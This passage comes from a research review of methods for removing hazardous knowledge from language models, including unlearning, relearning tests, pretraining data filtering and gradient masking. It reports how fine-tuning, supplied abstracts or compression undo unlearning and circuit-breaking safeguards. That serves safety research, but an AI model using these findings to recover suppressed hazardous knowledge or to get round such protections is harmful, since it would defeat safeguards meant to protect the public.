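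They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, with three methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. The facts came from a list of twentieth-century events, from MMLU and from WMDP. In each case they chose a strength of unlearning that cost the model no more than 5 percent of its accuracy on the retain set. They then calculated

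$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

It was at least 88 percent for all three methods and all three sources of facts.

That figure somewhat overstates the recovery because a model that knows nothing gets a quarter of the questions right by guessing. Suppose the original model scores 60 percent. A recovery rate of 88 percent then means a score of 52.8 percent, but guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 42 percent. The unlearned model has regained 27.8 of the original model's 35 points above chance, or 79 percent, which is still most of the knowledge.

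Deeb and Roger also checked that the retraining did not teach the held-out answers. They trained a model on four fifths of a list of invented random birthdays that it had never seen, and it scored at most 31.2 percent on the rest, not far above guessing. The need to preserve accuracy on the retain set did not explain the incomplete removal either. Even when they used RMU so aggressively that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 percent, retraining recovered much of the model's knowledge of historical dates.

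The exception was knowledge that a model had acquired by fine-tuning. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the invented birthdays and then tried to remove them, the recovery rate was below 35 percent for two of the three unlearning methods, though still high for RMU. They tested only one such set of facts, but the result suggests that experiments on invented authors and families may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

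A high recovery rate is strong evidence of suppression, but a low rate would not prove removal, because a method could suppress each fact in a different part of the network. Restoring some facts would then not restore the others.

The test also cannot measure the removal of a skill. Training on some programming problems helps a model solve others whether or not it has kept the skill, so no set of problems can be independent in the required sense. Deeb and Roger therefore left out the WMDP questions that test skills. Their results for WMDP resemble those for historical dates, which suggests that these methods suppress facts of all kinds, not that dangerous facts are especially hard to remove.

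### Knowledge that returns after compression

Developers often compress a finished model through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. With 4 bits per weight, for example, each weight can take only 16 values. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both round to 0.3, so compression erases the change. Rounding adds no information, so any knowledge that returns must have been in the weights already.

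In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that compression weakens forgetting more than it weakens general performance. They changed only the layers that matter most for forgetting, which made forgetting substantially more resistant to compression on TOFU and on MUSE, a benchmark based on books and news. Neither benchmark covers a hazardous field.

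*KUDA* (2026) presents an unlearning method that was tested on hazardous knowledge. Its effect on WMDP scores was about the same after the model was compressed to 8 or 4 bits, although the 4-bit models lost some general ability. The changes to the weights were therefore large enough to survive rounding, but they may still suppress the knowledge without removing it.

### Why retraining on some facts restores others

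Surprisingly, retraining a model on one set of unlearned facts can bring back an unrelated set. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) suggests that unlearning leaves the facts in place and adds a shared inhibitor that blocks them all. Retraining on any of the facts would switch off the inhibitor and make the others available too.

If this is right, several separate inhibitors should be harder to undo than one. Layered unlearning is meant to create them in stages. Given two groups of facts, A and B, a developer first trains the model to unlearn A while keeping B, which should produce an inhibitor for A alone. The developer then trains the model to unlearn both. Retraining on B may switch off whatever blocks B, but the inhibitor for A should remain.

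The researchers first tried this on a simple classifier that separated clusters of points from a uniform background. After ordinary unlearning, its accuracy on group A was 2 percent, and retraining on group B alone raised it to 93 percent. After layered unlearning, the same retraining raised it only to 30 percent. The protection worked in only one direction, since retraining on A still restored accuracy on B to 96 percent. They found similar one-way protection when they applied layered RMU to Zephyr-7B with three groups of facts. Retraining on the second group restored the third but not the first. The protection was weaker when they retrained the model on ordinary text instead of questions.

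These results fit the theory, but the researchers inferred the inhibitors from language models' behavior and did not locate them. By their account, layered unlearning also leaves the knowledge in the weights, behind more than one barrier.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* instead attributes the recovery to damage to the general representations that many facts share, which retraining on other facts repairs. In 50 unlearning runs on cybersecurity facts, retraining never raised accuracy above its level when general performance began to suffer, so the forgetting before that point lasted.

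Layered unlearning doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Its first stage removes A while preserving B, so it has to leave intact whatever A and B share. That could make the forgetting of A durable even if there are no inhibitors.

### Removing facts one at a time

The same paper turns its explanation into the most promising method so far for removing hazardous facts, known as CIR. Consider one layer of the network with weights $W$. Training on a fact changes them in proportion to $g\,a^\top$, where $a$ is the activation entering the layer and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For another fact with activation $a'$, the layer's output then changes in proportion to

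$$(g\,a^\top)\,a' = g\,(a \cdot a').$$

The damage to the second fact thus depends on how much the two activations overlap.

Suppose the fact that Paris is the capital of France has the activation $(3, 1, 0)$ and the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain has $(3, 0, 1)$, where the first number represents the general idea of a capital city. The dot product of the two activations is 9, and that of the Paris activation with itself is 10, so unlearning the Paris fact affects the Madrid fact 90 percent as strongly. In a small Llama model, the measured effect for this pair was 84 percent. If the developer sets the shared number to zero before unlearning, the overlap disappears.

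Real activations do not keep general ideas in separate slots. CIR therefore uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the directions along which activations vary most across the texts. It assumes that these common directions represent general ideas, and subtracts the average and the leading directions $v_i$:

$$a_{\text{specific}} = a - \sum_{i} (a \cdot v_i)\,v_i .$$

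It treats the gradients the same way before computing the change to the weights. The researchers removed 24 directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients.

The researchers tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biology questions and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP, writing three short sentences for each fact they wanted to remove. They stopped CIR as soon as the model's error on Wikipedia text rose by 0.1 percent. Two other methods had almost no effect within that limit, so the researchers raised the limit for those methods to 3 percent. They then retrained each model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest, as Deeb and Roger had done.

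After retraining, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times the best rival's for biology and 30 times for cybersecurity. These ratios are hard to interpret because the rivals did so badly. Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 points, so the best rival's drop in biology was at most 1.25 points. A simpler version of CIR, which never trained on harmless text and did less well than the full method, gives a better sense of scale. After retraining, its model still answered 51 percent of the biology questions and 41 percent of the cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

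The test was also small, since one fifth of the facts comes to roughly 22 questions in biology and 33 in cybersecurity. Some may have been easy to guess, because the correct answer was the longest option in about half of the 21 cybersecurity questions on which retraining helped. Still, this is the best evidence so far that a developer can permanently remove facts a model learned in pretraining.

### From a list of facts to a capability

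Removing some of the facts that a capability requires could remove the capability from a model, but this gives less protection against users who already know or can find the missing facts. Suppose a procedure depends on 20 specific facts and a method removes each with an independent probability of one half. The chance that the model keeps all 20 is about one in a million, but it would still have about ten of them, and a person who could look up the other ten would have a complete set.

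The facts in these experiments also do not cover everything a capability involves. The CIR researchers started from Deeb and Roger's version of WMDP, without the questions that test skills, and kept only questions whose answers were shorter than 60 characters. They showed that a model can lose short statements. Multiple-choice scores do not measure whether such a model is also worse at planning an experiment or finding out why one failed.

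Broad and precise methods also have opposite weaknesses. Li and colleagues trained CUT on general text about a field, and it lowered scores even on the 122 secret questions, so it affected facts that nobody had listed. RMU, a similar method, mostly suppresses knowledge, while CIR seems to remove it. However, the researchers measured CIR's effect on accuracy only for facts they had deliberately unlearned. To use CIR on a whole field, a developer would first have to list the field's dangerous facts.

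Finding and writing out a million facts would take much longer than unlearning them. CIR took about 2.2 seconds per biology fact on one graphics processor, so at that rate a million would take 26 days. The general damage to the model, tiny for about a hundred facts, might also add up.

Each fact may also need unlearning in several languages. When the researchers unlearned the English sentence about Paris in the small model, the effect was 54 percent as strong on the German version, 48 percent on the Spanish, 16 percent on the Russian and 4 percent on the Portuguese.

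### Damage to neighboring knowledge

A small rise in error on Wikipedia text does not show that a model has retained its knowledge of virology. Two projects from 2026 look more closely at the legitimate knowledge nearest to the target.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to protect this knowledge geometrically. The method feeds a model harmless questions that closely resemble hazardous ones, finds the directions that account for 95 percent of its activations, and restricts unlearning to changes that have no effect along those directions. Those directions took up, on average, only 8 percent of the available dimensions in the layers that Ronchetti altered. That seems to answer the worry that protecting benign abilities would leave no room for unlearning, although the share grows as the developer adds questions. Elsewhere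 in the network, it rose from 4 percent with 10 questions to 26.6 percent with 500.

Having room to make changes was not enough. The table shows results for the main version of the method on four small models, as percentages before and after unlearning. The last column is the share of hazardous requests that a model answered instead of refusing.

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Hazardous requests answered |
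|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 | 30.6 → 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 | 22.5 → 3.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 | 98.8 → 99.6 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 | 78.0 → 66.9 |

Three of the models kept nearly all their knowledge of cybersecurity. Granite lost much of it, but its MMLU score fell by twice as many points. The main benefit was that Qwen refused more often. SmolLM3, which had rarely refused before, kept answering. Ronchetti concludes that the method mostly steers models toward refusal and does not erase the facts.

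Ronchetti also reports that retraining did not restore Qwen's knowledge, but unlearning had removed little of it. The model's score had dropped by about 1.2 points on 1,987 questions, or some 24 answers, a margin Ronchetti acknowledges is narrow. The experiments also do not show that cybersecurity knowledge is impossible to separate, because they changed only the attention part of the last quarter of the layers. CIR worked best on the fully connected parts of earlier layers, where models are thought to store most facts.

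The harmless questions came from a benchmark in *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026), which has 2,583 pairs of texts on 68 subjects, such as encryption and chemical synthesis. Each pair covers one harmful and one benign use of the same subject. Kale and Harris fine-tuned models on both kinds of text and then tried to make them unlearn the harmful ones. Another model, GPT-5.4, rated how harmful the answers to harmful questions were and how helpful the answers to benign questions were, and the researchers subtracted the harmfulness rating from the helpfulness rating.

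They also fine-tuned a model on the benign texts alone, which gives something rare in research on hazardous knowledge: a reference close to the retraining standard, at least for the fine-tuning stage. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on benign texts only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Trained on benign texts and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
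| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

RMU did best among the unlearning methods but achieved only half the reference model's separation. It left more of the harmful behavior in place and lost some of the helpful behavior. Gradient ascent removed most of the harmful behavior but also most of the helpful behavior. Training a model to refuse gave a better balance than any unlearning method, but the comparison favored refusal because that model's training included refusals to all the harmful prompts and the test did not measure the knowledge it retained.

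The gap may shrink in larger models. RMU scored 0.26 on a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, 0.37 on the version with 7 billion, and 0.53 on the version with 32 billion. How well the methods separated the two uses of a subject also depended on the model. Automation was among the three easiest subjects for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, but among the three hardest for all four on Llama. A developer therefore can't assume that a subject that was easy to separate in one model will be easy in another.

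Kale and Harris excluded subjects with no benign use, such as bioterrorism, so their results concern fraud and disinformation more than weapons. The harmful texts came from GPT-3.5 and the benign ones from GPT-5, and a model may have learned to tell them apart partly by style. If so, harmful and benign uses of real scientific text could be harder to separate than these scores indicate.

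## Experiments on leaving hazardous data out of training

Data filtering is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a model still develops a capability when the documents that teach it are left out of training. Most influence estimates concern one document at a time, and unlearning starts from a model that has already been trained on the material. A developer who filters the data instead trains a new model without thousands or millions of related documents. Under the retraining standard, the forget set $F$ consists of the documents the filter removed, and the new model is $\Theta_R$ itself.

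A filtering experiment is easier to interpret when it succeeds than when it fails. If the filtered model lacks the hazardous ability, the remaining text was not enough to teach it, at least to a model of that size. If the model has the ability, it may have learned it from hazardous documents that the filter missed or from harmless ones that it kept. Filtering worked well in the two most detailed experiments, but both used fairly small models and removed text on whole fields from the training data.

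### A filter for biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. They wanted the models trained on filtered data to lack the knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test.

Their filter has two stages. For the first, they had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of the biology papers that WMDP's creators had collected as material to unlearn. The final list has 6,178 terms, and documents containing at least two of them go on to the second stage. More than 90 percent of documents contain fewer than two and stay in the training data without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier estimates the probability that a document belongs to the targeted material and removes the document if any part scores above about 1 percent. Building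 and running both stages took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the model.

The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document with two listed terms. It removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main part of training, which covered 500 billion tokens of web text, and 9.4 percent in a final phase of 50 billion tokens with more scientific text.

The researchers also had to fix the benchmark. Always picking the longest answer would score 46 percent, and three other language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions and kept the other 868. They also made a second version of the test, in which the model reads each answer separately and the one it gives the highest probability counts as its choice. Guessing would score 25 percent on either version.

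| Filter | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, answers read separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keyword list throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keyword list, then both stages in the final phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

Filtering removed at least 84 percent of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the models read the answers separately, but only 42 to 50 percent on multiple choice. The filtered models may have kept some relevant knowledge, or they may have used clues in the options that the repairs did not eliminate. Both kinds of model gained about two points after training on about 99,000 practice questions. The gap between them remained, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the filtered models' low scores.

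The differences between the three filters are too small to rank them. The first two differ by 1.4 points on multiple choice, or 12 questions. Filtering probably didn't improve general ability, since most of the rise in the average comes from a single reading test.

O’Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it could answer about half of the questions in the original benchmark, so the filter had to prevent only a modest amount of learning about the subject.

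### How much harmless text the filter removes

To measure the keyword list's errors, the researchers ran it on 30,330 labeled documents, about 36 percent of which were targets. Its recall was 98.21 percent and its precision 44.02 percent. Out of every 10,000 targets, it therefore finds 9,821, and the total number of documents it removes along with them is

$$\frac{9{,}821}{0.4402} \approx 22{,}310,$$

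of which about 12,490 are harmless. The 179 targets it misses would be too few to teach a model that needs 250 documents, but more than enough for one that needs 50.

Both figures depend on how the researchers built the test. To include ordinary web pages, they took ones that the keyword list had already flagged and had a language model label them. The list could not miss any target among these pages, and it wrongly removed every harmless one. Without them, its precision was 58.28 percent and its recall 98.02 percent. The recall figure therefore measures performance on scientific papers and versions of them that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. Nobody knows how many relevant web pages the list missed.

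Targets are much rarer in a real collection of text, so precision is lower. Suppose 1 percent of web documents are targets. This is plausible because a more lenient version of the two-stage filter, which removed only documents the classifier rated more likely than not to be targets, took out 0.94 percent. A million documents would then contain 10,000 targets. The keyword list removes 8.42 percent of documents, or 84,200. If it still found 9,821 of the targets, about 74,400 of the documents it removed would be harmless, and its precision would be only 12 percent.

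The classifier can keep many of these documents in the training data. In the final phase of training, adding it lowered the share of documents removed from 9.36 to 4.96 percent. But the filtering still removes much more than the hazardous material, and its effect on neighboring subjects is uncertain. The researchers claim only that abilities unrelated to biology did not suffer. They left virology and medical genetics out of their measure of harmless biology because those subjects overlap so much with WMDP.

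### Further training and borrowed knowledge

Filtered models hold up much better in relearning tests than unlearned ones. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the collection of papers that WMDP's questions came from, which contained many of the answers. The models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking did, a method related to RMU that also scrambles the activations hazardous text produces.

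In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The protection from circuit breaking quickly failed, but the filtered models' scores did not change. Because harmless text can restore only what a model has already learned, this result shows more directly that the filtered models lacked the hazardous knowledge.

The attack's 300 million tokens are only about 0.05 percent of the text on which the models originally trained. The researchers admit that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues expect finding good training text to be the greater obstacle, because WMDP and its datasets were expensive to make. However, the papers used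 in this attack came from PubMed, a public database, and collecting published papers should cost less than commissioning expert questions.

Someone who has the right text may not need to fine-tune the model. The researchers had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of the target papers, each hard for a nonexpert to answer unaided but easy with the abstract. The filtered models did well once the abstract was in the prompt. This is the ununlearning that Shumailov and colleagues predicted, although looking up an answer in a paragraph is much easier than working one out from scattered hints. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the abstracts, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and abstracts used together.

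A search tool can put such text into the prompt automatically. It is still unclear how far that makes up for missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field, and that nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of large models.

### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford studied how the effects of filtering change with model size. They were limited to models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, which are too small to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical data as a proxy for hazardous data and tried to preserve the rest of biology. They counted symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, virology and immunology as medicine, but not public health, psychology or genetics with no medical use.

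Filtering out whole documents works poorly because medical text is scattered across many of them. In one collection of educational web pages, about 77 percent of documents contained at least one medical token. A document classifier marked 18 percent of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing them would discard as much non-medical text as medical text and still leave medical passages in many other documents.

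Rathi and Radford labeled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into features that people can often describe in words. They found 600 features related to medicine. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. The second rule lets the label cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter". Labeling all the training data this way would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier on a labeled sample.

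The researchers then tried two ways of filtering tokens. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but is never trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. In a comparison at 521 million weights, token filtering made the model as bad at predicting medical text as document filtering did, but did less harm to its predictions of biology papers.

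The largest filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably drop, although token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. Rathi and Radford also had another language model grade answers to common health questions. Token filtering reduced correctness at least tenfold, and one model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

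Filtering again withstood further training better than unlearning did, but the margin varied by method. The researchers fine-tuned the models with 1.8 billion weights on medical papers until the models predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. This took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after unlearning with RMU, three times as many after loss masking, and 13 times as many after token removal. The advantage of document filtering was much smaller than in the biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, but the two results are hard to compare because that experiment compared filtering with circuit breaking and measured recovery by test scores.

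### What a compute slowdown measures

For their largest models, Rathi and Radford report a compute slowdown of more than 7,000-fold from token removal and about 30-fold from document filtering. The term does not mean that training took longer. Suppose a filtered model trained with an amount of computation $C_f$ reaches a certain error on medical text, and an unfiltered model would reach the same error with a smaller amount $C_b$. The slowdown is

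$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}.$$

A 7,000-fold slowdown means the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much computation.

The ratio looks dramatic partly because error falls slowly as computation grows. In experiments like these, error usually follows a power law, $L \propto C^{-\alpha}$, with a small exponent $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, a model with 1/7,000 of the computation would have about 56 percent more error, and one with 1/30 would have about 19 percent more. Both increases are large for a language model, but the first is only about three times the second, while 7,000 is over 200 times 30.

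The figure of 7,000 probably also depends on extrapolation. When developers split computation most efficiently between model size and training data, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of weights. The largest of these models would then have taken about 890 times as much computation as the smallest. An unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the largest model's computation would be smaller than any in the series, so its error has to be estimated by extending the line through the measured errors. The test scores don't depend on that line, so they are firmer evidence that the filter worked.

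### The effect of label errors

Rathi and Radford also tested how quickly filtering fails when the labels are wrong, which is close to a test of redundancy, since errors put some of the sources back. They took the labels from their best classifier and switched each one at random with probability $r$. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$, the share of wrong labels becomes

$$e = 1 - a(1-r) - (1-a)r.$$

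The classifier agreed with the sparse autoencoder on 89 percent of tokens, so its own error rate was 11 percent. Switching a tenth of the labels raises the total error rate to 18.8 percent and lets through about a tenth of the medical tokens that the filter would have caught.

A small increase in labeling errors made filtering much less effective when the labels were good, but mattered less when they were already bad. The redundancy argument implies this pattern if a small remainder of the sources teaches a large part of the ability. Random errors may exaggerate the problem, because they spread the leaked tokens over every medical topic, whereas a real filter's misses cluster in particular topics.

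A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold for removing a token. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text, along with a lot of harmless text. Large enough models can learn most of what they need from the harmless text that remains, but performance on other subjects still falls as the threshold drops.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering was roughly ten times less effective when it began 40 percent of the way through training than when it began at the start. A developer who discovers a gap in the filter halfway through an expensive training run cannot fully undo the effects by fixing the filter then.

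### Why filtering can improve with scale

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew. Larger models should also need fewer of the hazardous documents that a filter misses to acquire a skill, because they generally learn more from each example. Both claims can be true because they concern different comparisons.

The slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one. Suppose the unfiltered model's error on medical text falls as $C^{-\alpha}$ and the filtered model's error falls more slowly, as $C^{-\alpha'}$, with $\alpha' < \alpha$. Matching the two errors gives

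$$S \propto C_f^{\,1-\alpha'/\alpha}.$$

The slowdown grows with computation, but the filtered model's error keeps falling. If $\alpha'$ is half of $\alpha$, a hundredfold increase in computation raises the slowdown tenfold and improves the filtered model as much as a tenfold increase would improve an unfiltered one. The large filtered model is therefore further behind its unfiltered counterpart than the small one was, but it has more medical knowledge than the small one.

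The risk of misuse depends on what a filtered model can do, not on how far it lags behind an unfiltered model that nobody released. If a model trained with $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations had a slowdown of 7,000, it would know as much about the removed subject as an unfiltered model trained with about $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations. That is nearly half the compute used to train each model in the biology experiment. If the trend continued, the slowdown at $10^{26}$ operations would be larger and the remaining knowledge smaller, but the experiments used far less compute than that.

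The trend might also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a capable enough model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, or from a few that a search tool finds. Their fine-tuning experiment provides slight evidence for this, since larger models needed less medical text to catch up, relative to the computation used in pretraining, after either filtering or RMU. Larger models also usually train on more text, so a filter with the same recall lets more target documents through. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether larger models will need more extensive filtering.

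Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain useful for monitored models even if it becomes less effective with scale, because it would force a model to reason where the monitor can see it.

### Whole fields, narrow topics and attitudes

In Casper and colleagues' reading of the research so far, filters seem to give lasting protection when they remove an entire scientific or engineering field, but not when they target narrower scientific topics, or attitudes such as toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests.

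The reconstruction argument is one reason to expect this, because removing a whole field also removes most of the text a model could use to rebuild any one part of it.

However, the review's only evidence on narrow topics is a 2025 study by Boyi Wei and colleagues on evaluating the biological risks of open-weight "bio-foundation models", which learn from biological data such as genetic sequences. Left-out sequences can closely resemble those that remain, because related organisms share much of their genetic material. Technical prose on a rare laboratory method may have no near copies. Comparing this study with those on broad topics therefore also changes the kind of model and the kind of data, so it cannot show that breadth made the difference.

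The evidence on attitudes comes from ordinary language models. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied a safety classifier to the training data as part of a broader method for building safer models. O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of a filtered model from that project and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. The variants also produced harmful answers when prompts contained examples of such answers.

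O'Brien and colleagues suspect that attitudes differ from scientific knowledge because a model doesn't need precise knowledge to express them. It can be rude or attempt a harmful request using words that are common in harmless text. Scientific facts come from a small subset of documents, so removing those documents can make a difference. The CIR researchers made a similar distinction between facts and tendencies for unlearning.

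Filtering out a whole field does not guarantee success either. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 percent relative to chance, without loss of useful abilities. A brief unofficial summary of the paper gives the scores as 33.7 percent before filtering and 30.8 percent after. If guessing would score 25 percent, filtering removed 2.9 of the model's 8.7 points above chance and left two thirds of them.

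On the same measure, the filters in the biology experiment removed 42 to 50 percent on multiple choice. That effect is larger but of the same order. Scores were near chance only on the stricter version of that test, with the answers read separately. Casper and colleagues also mention a filter that proved ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They suspect that much depends on the details of each filter, which developers often leave out of what they publish.

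### Whether medicine can stand in for a dangerous field

Medicine is in some ways an easy subject to filter, because it has a large vocabulary of its own and there is plenty of labeled text for training a classifier. Words such as "catheter" and "diagnosis" mark a passage as medical even when the rest of it is ordinary English. Even so, Rathi and Radford's classifier disagreed with its reference labels on about one token in nine.

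The dangerous part of biology has no distinctive vocabulary. A paper on how a virus spreads may use the same terms whether its purpose is to design a vaccine or to make the virus more transmissible, and the same paper may serve both purposes. A random sample of terms from the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells", "coronaviruses" and even "bioinformatics". A filter that relies on such a list removes much of virology and immunology, not just the hazardous parts.

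Both main experiments therefore tested removing a field. They are good evidence that a developer can keep a model from learning a broad subject if they are willing to give up most of the text about it. They provide much less evidence about whether a developer can remove only the hazardous part, which would be more useful. That would require a filter to separate hazardous documents from harmless ones that use the same words and methods and often have the same authors. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information.

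In other ways, medicine is a harder test than some dangerous subjects. The field is enormous, and medical remarks turn up in news, fiction and advice columns. A specialized laboratory technique might appear in far fewer places, nearly all of them scientific papers, so a developer could find most of its sources by searching a few databases. If the technique also has few legitimate uses, removing too much would do little harm. Results for medicine therefore probably understate the difficulty of removing subjects whose harmful and harmless uses share the same literature, and overstate it for rare techniques with a small literature of their own.

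Harmful and useful knowledge are especially hard to separate in cybersecurity. Casper and colleagues single out offensive hacking and defensive security as abilities so intertwined that nobody yet knows whether filtering can limit one without limiting the other. A keyword list could find most writing about software vulnerabilities, but defenders need that writing too.

The tests also measure knowledge more than practical ability, since WMDP and the medical exams consist mostly of questions with short answers. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier identifies tokens about medicine, while the aim is to remove tokens that improve medical ability. The influence studies of mathematics suggest that the two may differ. General lessons in experimental design or troubleshooting would pass a biology filter, and a model could apply them once somebody supplied the missing facts.

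## Experiments on isolating a capability or training a new model without it

A data filter has to find nearly all the relevant text, because the model learns from whatever the filter misses. Two methods avoid this requirement. Selective gradient masking keeps the unwanted text in the training data but confines most of what the model learns from it to a few weights, which the developer later deletes. Distillation after unlearning trains a new model on the outputs of an unlearned one, so the developer has to label only enough text to run an unlearning method. In relearning tests on small models, both methods performed nearly as well as filtering. There is less evidence for large models and for hazardous subjects.

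### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed choosing which weights each piece of training text can change. The model processes the text and makes its predictions as usual, but the training program blocks the resulting updates to the weights in some parts of the network. If all the text on one subject can change only one region, deleting that region should remove the model's knowledge of that subject.

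Developers can filter out text they have labeled, so the method is useful only if it also works on unlabeled text. Cloud and colleagues found signs that it does. They trained a model with 303 million weights and, whenever the next word was "California", updated only the weights that feed one particular activation. After training, the words most closely aligned with that activation included Oregon, Texas, Florida and Sacramento, although the researchers had not restricted the updates for any of those words. They use the term "absorption" for this tendency of related material to collect in the same region as the labeled examples.

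The effect was weaker for virology. In *Gradient Routing*, the researchers routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", in a model with 700 million weights. They then deleted the weights that those tokens had trained and retrained the model briefly. Its error rose by 0.18 nats on virology text and 0.03 on other text. A reader pointed out that the retraining had used only two virology examples but much more varied general text. When the researchers retrained on the original mixture, the error on virology stayed about 0.1 nats above its starting level, which makes the correct token about 10 percent less likely on average.

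### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version. In every block of the network, they reserve some neurons and an attention head, a component that carries information between tokens, for the unwanted subject. They then sort the training text into three groups:

| Text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that change |
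|---|---|---|
| Labeled as unwanted | All | Reserved only |
| Labeled as harmless | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

For text labeled as unwanted, the program calculates corrections to all the weights but discards those to the ordinary weights. For text labeled as harmless, it sets the reserved weights to zero before the model makes its prediction, so the model learns to work without them. Unlabeled text, which includes most of the harmless text and any unwanted text the classifier missed, goes through ordinary training. When training ends, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

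The original version of gradient routing blocked gradients at the activations. This also cut off the training signal to earlier layers, and it still let unwanted text change some weights outside the reserved region. In a test on Wikipedia, the resulting model had roughly the same error as a filtered model only 20 percent of the way through training.

### How unlabeled text ends up in the reserved weights

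A simplified example shows how absorption could work. Suppose the score a model gives to the correct next word is

$$s = w_u a_u + w_o a_o,$$

where $a_u$ is the activation of a reserved neuron, $a_o$ is that of an ordinary neuron, and $w_u$ and $w_o$ are their weights. Training on an unlabeled Spanish sentence changes each weight in proportion to its neuron's activation, so the score rises in proportion to $a_u^2 + a_o^2$. If both activations are 1, each neuron accounts for half of the improvement. But if labeled Spanish text has already taught the reserved neuron to respond to Spanish with an activation of 3, that neuron accounts for nine tenths of it. Deleting the neuron then removes nine tenths of what the unlabeled sentence taught.

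This happens only if unlabeled text passes through the reserved weights. DEMix, an earlier design, gives each field its own module and activates only one module at a time. It treats an unlabeled Spanish sentence as general text, so the sentence trains the general module, and deleting the Spanish module does not remove the sentence's effect.

Shilov and colleagues tested for absorption in a model they had trained on English and Spanish stories. They fed it new stories without any masking and measured the size of the corrections relative to the weights. By this measure, Spanish stories produced larger corrections in the reserved weights, and English stories produced larger ones in the other weights. This supports the explanation, but the reserved weights are a small part of the network, so the other weights could still change more in absolute terms. The researchers had also trained this model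 with perfect labels, so the test shows what happens once the reserved weights have specialized, but not whether they specialize as well when many labels are missing.

### Removing Spanish from a story model

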